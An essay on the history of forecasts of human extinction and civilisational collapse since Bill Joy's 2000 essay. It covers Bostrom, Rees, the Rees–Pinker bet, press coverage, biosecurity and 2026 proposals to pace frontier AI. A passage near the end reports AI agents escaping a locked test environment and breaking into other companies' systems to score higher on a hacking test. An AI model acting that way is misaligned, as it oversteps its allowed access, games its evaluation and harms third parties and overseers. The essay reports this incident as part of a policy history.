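Superintelligence fits the scheme awkwardly. Bostrom wanted it developed early because it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnology favoured attackers. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. That may be true, but with more time to prepare, people might design a better machine.

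Joy's essay had asked for inspectors and an oath for scientists. Bostrom thought other states might also have to use force against a country that insisted on developing assemblers without adequate regulation, even before it had attacked anyone.

### Rees on error and terror

Rees was more concerned with who would use the technology. In the prologue to his book, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces, he argues that threats from individuals and small groups will overshadow the nuclear threat. A fanatic might cause a catastrophe deliberately (terror), or a well-run laboratory might release a fast-spreading pathogen by mistake (error). Rees thought a misfit with the mindset of people who write computer viruses would be enough to cause a catastrophe, without an organised network.

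The risk of a biological disaster depends on how many people are able to cause one. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the yearly chance that at least one would do so is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand such people and 63 per cent with a million. Rees expected thousands or even millions of people to have the means by 2020. However, nobody knows the individual rate, and training in biology does not by itself provide a dangerous virus or a way to spread it.

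Rees conceded that a world in which millions of people could each destroy everything might be too unstable ever to exist. He expected attacks and accidents on the scale of the worst recent terrorism long before technology reached that point, and thought they could become so common that society "corrodes and regresses". He gave "our present civilisation on Earth" no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century.

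Rees compared his forecast with the risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cold War. He reported that some experts put that total risk as high as 50 per cent, which is 1.5 per cent a year if spread evenly over about 45 years. Even odds over a century require only 0.7 per cent a year, so Rees's forecast implies about half the yearly risk that those experts estimated for the Cold War.

Bostrom treated physics experiments separately because a disaster was very unlikely but its damage could be unlimited. Particle accelerators smash atoms together, and physicists had considered whether a collision might destroy space itself or produce a strangelet, a hypothetical form of nuclear matter that could consume the Earth. Such outcomes seemed impossible to him under the best theories of the time. Cosmic rays also produce more concentrated collisions in nature than accelerators did, although he allowed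 that some factor other than concentration might matter.

Rees focused less on disputing the physics than on who should decide whether risky experiments go ahead. With six billion people alive, a one-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth would mean 120 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Few people would let a laboratory run an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. According to Yetman's *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (2026), Rees wanted experiments with such "doomsday downsides" to go ahead only with public approval. Bostrom suggested a public watchdog that could commission reviews in advance, since the physicists who judged the danger often had a personal stake in the experiment.

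### The bet on a million casualties

Bostrom remarked that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could never collect. In 2002 Rees publicly bet $1,000 on a smaller catastrophe, a biological disaster by 2020. Hennessy, in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, quotes the book's version, in which bioerror or bioterror "will have killed a million people". The version on the Long Bets website requires a million casualties from a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. That version is looser in counting casualties, who can include people who fall ill and recover, but stricter in setting a six-month limit.

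The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, arguing among other things that people overrate the probability of disasters they can easily imagine. The stake was $400, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men. Covid-19 had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020, and another 1.4 million by December. The death toll was high enough for the bet, but people disputed whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which would make it bioerror, or had passed naturally from animals to people.

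In *Betting men* (2024), Pinker explained that neither man had foreseen such an ambiguous case, so they agreed to let a question on the forecasting site Metaculus decide it. The question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), would resolve "Yes" only if at least two agencies called a laboratory origin more likely than not. It resolved "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

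The result settles very little about the virus. Ridley had expected most of the eleven eligible agencies to say nothing either way, and Pinker himself put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6 shortly before he won. In January 2025, after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence, and it still considered both origins plausible (Fortune, 2025). In the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin. A proven leak would show that error can kill millions, but it would support only part of Rees's case, because civilisation survived Covid comfortably.

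### What the percentages measure

Before Bostrom or Rees, the philosopher John Leslie estimated in *The End of the World* (1996) that the risk of human extinction was about 30 per cent over the next five centuries. Joy quoted this figure in his essay but left out the time period. He also cited Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of "making it through", but gave no figure of his own.

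| Author | Event | Period | Risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | human extinction | five centuries | about 30% | judgment after a survey of threats |
| Kurzweil | not making it through | none given | under 50% | general judgment, by a self-described optimist |
| Bostrom | extinction or permanent loss of potential | none given | 25% or more | judgment from scenarios and indirect arguments |
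| Rees | end of present civilisation | to 2100 | 50% or more | judgment about weapons, error and terror |

Leslie's estimate is much lower than Rees's when both cover the same period. Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent over 500 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving one century is the fifth root of 0.7, or about 0.93, which leaves a risk of roughly 7 per cent. Rees's 50 per cent is seven times as high, but both estimates could be right, because Rees's is for the collapse of civilisation, which could happen without everyone dying. The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. If nearly all the danger comes with new technologies in the next hundred years, most of Leslie's 30 per cent falls within that century.

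Bostrom's figure is harder to compare because he gave no period for it. He wrote that a probability below 25 per cent would be "misguided". If he meant within one century, the danger is more than three times Leslie's average rate. If he meant within a thousand years, it is less than 3 per cent a century. More recent forecasters have sometimes been clearer. Yetman cites Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2026 gave a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger specified a cause, an event and a period, although his estimate is also a personal judgment.

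### The doomsday argument

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the risk. The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability and add them up, taking care not to count the same future twice. The indirect way is to find general facts that constrain the total. One is that astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations, which implies that some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space is almost never completed. If that step lies ahead of humanity, our prospects are poor, but Bostrom thought it could just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life.

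The doomsday argument, which Leslie defended at length, starts from a person's place in the order of human births. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone who has looked at the known threats gives the smaller total a probability of 10 per cent. If people should think of themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever live, a birth position near 100 billion is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then raises the 10 per cent to about 99.

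The arithmetic is sound, so critics dispute the assumption about random draws. Nobody picked today's people from a pool that included the unborn. It is also unclear whether the pool should include posthumans or intelligent machines. Another reply is that if people may reason as though chance had selected them, they should also consider their own existence more likely when more people exist in total. This favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand and brings the answer back to 10 per cent. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that humanity's situation did not meet its conditions. The argument also needs an initial estimate to revise, so it cannot replace judgment about particular dangers.

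### Judgment or guesswork

Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called Rees's even odds "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork", though he found the biological danger compelling and complained that Rees had few remedies for it. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, recalled earlier predictions of apocalypse that had not come true and had more faith in human good sense than Rees did. He also pointed out that the book's title had lost its original question mark and gained a subtitle about a "50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, disagreed about the book's tone and found no scaremongering in it.

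The subtitle misstated the forecast. In Vision's interview *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely everyone would die. He said people who found him too pessimistic were "in denial" about the growing power of individuals. His explanation clarifies the event he had in mind, but not why its probability should be 50 per cent rather than 20. He was vaguer still later, when, as the Cambridge research centre CSER quotes him, he expected a "bumpy ride" through the century, with luck needed to avoid at least some catastrophic setbacks.

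Bostrom had called his own figure a "subjective opinion" from the start. He argued that even a 1 per cent risk would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake. That is a good enough reason to fund research, but it is less useful for deciding whether to bomb another country's laboratory, because that decision depends heavily on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

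## Why public attention moved away

The best evidence of how long newspapers stayed interested in Joy's subject comes from studies that counted articles about AI and nanotechnology over many years. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs about AI or robots, and paid three people to read each of the roughly 8,000 they found. The share of articles that mentioned AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and began to climb steeply only in late 2009.

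Joy's essay therefore came out between the two turning points, when the newspaper's interest in AI was already low. Over the thirty years, the readers found only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI, fewer than eight a year. That count is probably too high, because a mention was included even if only one of three readers identified it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different subject, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

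*Clarkson Research Group Calls for Media Scrutiny of Nanotechnology* (2006) describes how Brenton Faber and two students at Clarkson University studied 303 North American articles about nanotechnology published between 1986 and 2000. They found almost nothing but praise until 2000, when steady coverage of the social consequences began, all of it based on opinion and speculation. Joy may have prompted this coverage, but so may President Clinton's announcement of a large nanotechnology programme that January.

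Friedman and Egolf (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*, followed 29 American and British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. They found 367 articles on risks to health or the environment, about 6 per cent of those outlets' nanotechnology coverage. Of these, 105 discussed runaway technology (gray goo and self-copying robots). That theme lasted from 2000 to about 2004, while the yearly number of American articles on risk kept rising until 2006. Coverage of nanotechnology's dangers had shifted from extinction to toxic particles.

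Two people from outside science had kept the runaway theme going that long. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, a swarm of tiny self-copying robots escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and hunts the staff. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and gray goo made the headlines. Gray goo came up in 41 per cent of the British risk articles that Friedman and Egolf collected, but in only 9 per cent of the American ones. The prince wrote in a newspaper column in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet. The revival was small even in Britain. The prince's first remarks led to six articles, and his column led to eight.

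### The response in Silicon Valley

Joy most needed to persuade the people who were building the technology. Three weeks after his essay went online, *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) reported that they were unimpressed. Joy told Chaudhry that ordinary people seemed to get the point more easily than the industry. Jennifer Cobb, a theologian who had worked in the industry for 20 years, blamed a gold-rush mentality in which everyone wanted to build a company and take it public as fast as possible. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, answered that other countries would develop the technology anyway and that the market had worked well so far.

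This indifference is well documented, but it cannot explain why the press lost interest, because it already existed when press interest was at its height. It does help explain why no company adopted Joy's proposals. Cobb's diagnosis is doubtful, because the rush to sell shares ended within a year and people in Silicon Valley did not become more supportive of relinquishment when they had more time to think.

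### The crash and the attacks of September 2001

The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares peaked on 10 March 2000, two days before the *Washington Post* reported Joy's warning. Pethokoukis notes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the index did not regain its peak until 2015, and he treats Joy's essay as a symbolic end to the optimism of the 1990s. By December 2003, Sun's shares had fallen 95 per cent from their high.

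The crash may have weakened Joy's case in two ways. He had argued that commercial competition would push the technologies forward, which was harder to believe while technology companies were failing. He also owed much of his audience to his position at a celebrated company. Both explanations are guesses, since no editor is on record as dropping the subject because share prices fell. Computer chips kept improving, so the crash did not weaken Joy's technical argument.

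Joy thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people pay attention, though he doubted that they had learned the right lessons. In the *Wired* interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) asked him whether he was more or less worried than before. Joy said his biggest worry in 2000 had been that people weren't paying attention.

The September 11 hijackers had shown that a small group could kill thousands of people, but they used knives and airliners, not the self-replicating technologies Joy had warned about. The American government responded with a war on terrorism, which Joy worried would produce a police state. He still preferred that scientists regulate themselves.

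The attacks may also have kept Joy from publishing a book. He told Reiss that he had written two manuscripts after the essay. The first was a wake-up call, which he said was "obviously not the book we need anymore". He did not name September 11 as the reason, but it was the change he had just described. The second proposed remedies, and he held it back because he was not satisfied with them. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he said. He also admitted that the original essay would have been less striking if it had included solutions.

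### A story without new events

Joy's silence mattered because reporters depended on events. Friedman and Egolf found that 68.5 per cent of the American articles on nanotechnology risk, and 58 per cent of the British ones, covered a new report, an event or a remark by a well-known person. Without these, the number of articles dropped. Joy published no book, left Sun in September 2003 and founded no lasting organisation that could issue reports on extinction. From 2005, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Wilson Center in Washington did this for nanoparticle safety, and newspapers regularly covered its reports and press conferences. This evidence is indirect, but it makes Joy's lack of an organisation one of the more convincing causes.

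Even with an organisation, nanotechnology was a minor story. In *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* (2005), the media analyst Andrew Laing reported that leading American and Canadian news outlets had each published slightly more than one substantial item a month on it in 2004. The Wilson Center, which sponsored the event where he spoke, reported his finding that American publications averaged eight items a month on stem cell research. Over half of the American nanotechnology coverage ran in the business pages, and the most common risk it mentioned was that investors might lose money. Toumey wrote in *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005) that the United States had practically no history of public awareness of the subject.

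Joy told Reiss that he expected no real discussion until there was "a really big accident", and perhaps not even then. A smaller accident did not start one. In August 2009, reports emerged that two workers had died and five had become seriously ill at a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles. None of the American newspapers in Friedman and Egolf's study covered it.

### Nanotechnology turns to funding and toxicity

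The best-known argument over whether anyone could build Drexler's assembler took place after most of the replies to Joy. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to control every atom near a chemical reaction. Its manipulators, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a manipulator would not come off in the right place.

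Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, guide reactions without gripping each atom separately. Smalley then asked what an enzyme could make outside water, since living cells do not produce steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would mechanically press reactive molecules together in the right positions, without using enzymes.

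Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's design. His question about chemistry was fair, though, and Drexler had no working machine to answer it with. It mattered more to the public debate that a Nobel laureate had declared runaway nanorobots impossible. Smalley closed by accusing Drexler and his followers of scaring children.

*Chemical & Engineering News* printed that exchange on 1 December 2003. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, with less than 1 per cent for the Environmental Protection Agency.

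Several of Joy's worries appear in the law. Congress required the national programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a study of how to develop the field responsibly, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defensive technologies. Kurzweil had linked nanotechnology and machine intelligence that April in the *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, where he repeated to Congress his forecasts for computers and predicted products that cost pennies a pound. The law's clauses on these concerns did not restrict research, and its main purpose was to speed research up.

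The National Research Council, the main scientific adviser to the US government, carried out the review under a *Statement of Task* that repeats the instructions in the act. In 2006 the council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what Drexler's kind of manufacturing would achieve. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a later overview by the Congressional Research Service, lists the main policy issues as American leadership, large-scale manufacturing, and environmental, health and safety concerns.

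Drexler also backed away from gray goo in 2004. He said he wished he had never used the term, and he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that small factories could do molecular manufacturing without any machine that copied itself in the wild. That July, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concluded in a report that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. They recommended keeping nanoparticles out of sunscreens and cosmetics until researchers knew more about them.

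Pethokoukis suggests that Joy's essay may have helped steer American funding away from Drexler's ideas and towards materials such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. If so, the essay brought about a small part of the relinquishment Joy wanted. But officials had other reasons to prefer these materials, which chemists already knew how to make and companies could soon sell.

### Biology turns to biosecurity

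A week after the September 11 attacks, somebody began sending letters that contained anthrax spores. They killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the case supports Joy's fear of a single malicious person, but gives less support to his claim that such a person would need only knowledge, because Ivins had the resources of a government laboratory.

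The US government raised its yearly spending on civilian biodefence from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. In 2003 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report on dual-use research, which has a good purpose but could also be used to do harm. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before scientists carried them out or published them, and proposed a national advisory board, which the government set up in 2004.

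This came closest to what Joy wanted of everything that followed his essay, since it treated some knowledge as dangerous and relied on scientists to judge one another's work. It was far milder than relinquishment, though, because reviewers would let most experiments go ahead. Microbiologists, health officials and security specialists now led the discussion, and they talked about outbreaks and attacks but seldom about human extinction. Joy joined them at least once, in October 2005, when he and Kurzweil wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus had been foolish.

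The record is clearer for biotechnology than for nanotechnology or AI. The anthrax letters led directly to new spending, and the mousepox experiment that had alarmed Bostrom was one of the Fink committee's main examples. We can only infer how far this drew attention away from Joy's wider argument.

### AI turns to small groups

Fast and Horvitz also listed the newspaper's subject labels that were most strongly associated with AI in each period. Those for 2000 to 2004 included drones, vacuum cleaners and dolls. Readers who knew robots as vacuum cleaners had little reason to fear a robot species. Interest in the subject probably faded because there was little visible progress, though the study counts articles and does not test why editors chose them.

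The argument continued among enthusiasts. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. They first aimed to create machines smarter than people as soon as possible. Yudkowsky soon decided that such a machine might not share human aims, and the institute turned to that problem. There is little documented evidence that Joy influenced its founding, but his warning did reach Yudkowsky's circle. A member of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, posted the *Washington Post* story on the day it appeared. Three weeks later Greg A, the head of a small software company, replied that humanity could extend its control of the universe with the kind of technology his company was developing.

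Fast and Horvitz say it is unclear why coverage rose after 2009. They point to two possible reasons, advances in neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and a front-page story in 2009 about a meeting of computer scientists, some of whom wondered whether to limit research. Horvitz had convened the meeting, so he was well placed to know about it but may have been inclined to give it weight. Between 2010 and 2015, "doomsday" was among the labels associated with AI.

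### The question returns in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the AI industry made rapid progress but also had an alarming incident. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

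A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This was the "broad outpouring of concern within the industry" that Joy had found lacking in 2000. A statement with so many signatures probably took longer than a week to organise, so the break-ins can't fully explain it.

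The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI that increasingly builds its own successors. They did not ask anybody to stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their reason for the request, which is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

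Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to bring this about. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

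| | Joy, 2000 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to limit | the pursuit of certain knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | nothing yet, but develop the means to slow automated AI research | how fast companies make their models more capable |
| For how long | no end date | long enough to deal with new risks | perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
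| Who would enforce it | inspectors, and scientists bound by an oath | an international effort with US support | government, outside testers and evaluators inside companies |

The 2026 proposals would be easier to enforce than Joy's. He feared technologies that needed no large facilities, but companies train the most advanced AI models in enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. A trained model, however, is a set of files that a thief could copy, and then Joy's problem returns. Merkle's objection about other countries still applies, which is why the signers wanted an international effort.

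Joy's critics in 2000 thought the industry was too busy selling shares to listen. In 2026 one of the loudest warnings came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but noted that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Bill Gates, long retired from running Microsoft, was in a position more like Joy's. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called for the risks of AI to be "the world's top priority" and accused the industry of knowingly playing them down.

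Amodei also used Joy's language. The section on the use of AI for destruction in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is titled "A surprising and terrible empowerment". The blogger madplay recognised the phrase from Joy's 2000 essay, where it described the power that new technology would give "extreme individuals".

Joy's own public position had softened long before. In a talk discussed in Danaylov's *Bill Joy At TED* (2010), he said that people can't pick the future but can steer it. He later invested in clean energy at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. In a more recent talk, he looked back on computing from 1975 to 2025. The abstract, in Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, lists managing technology, climate change and the future of AI computing as topics but does not mention extinction.
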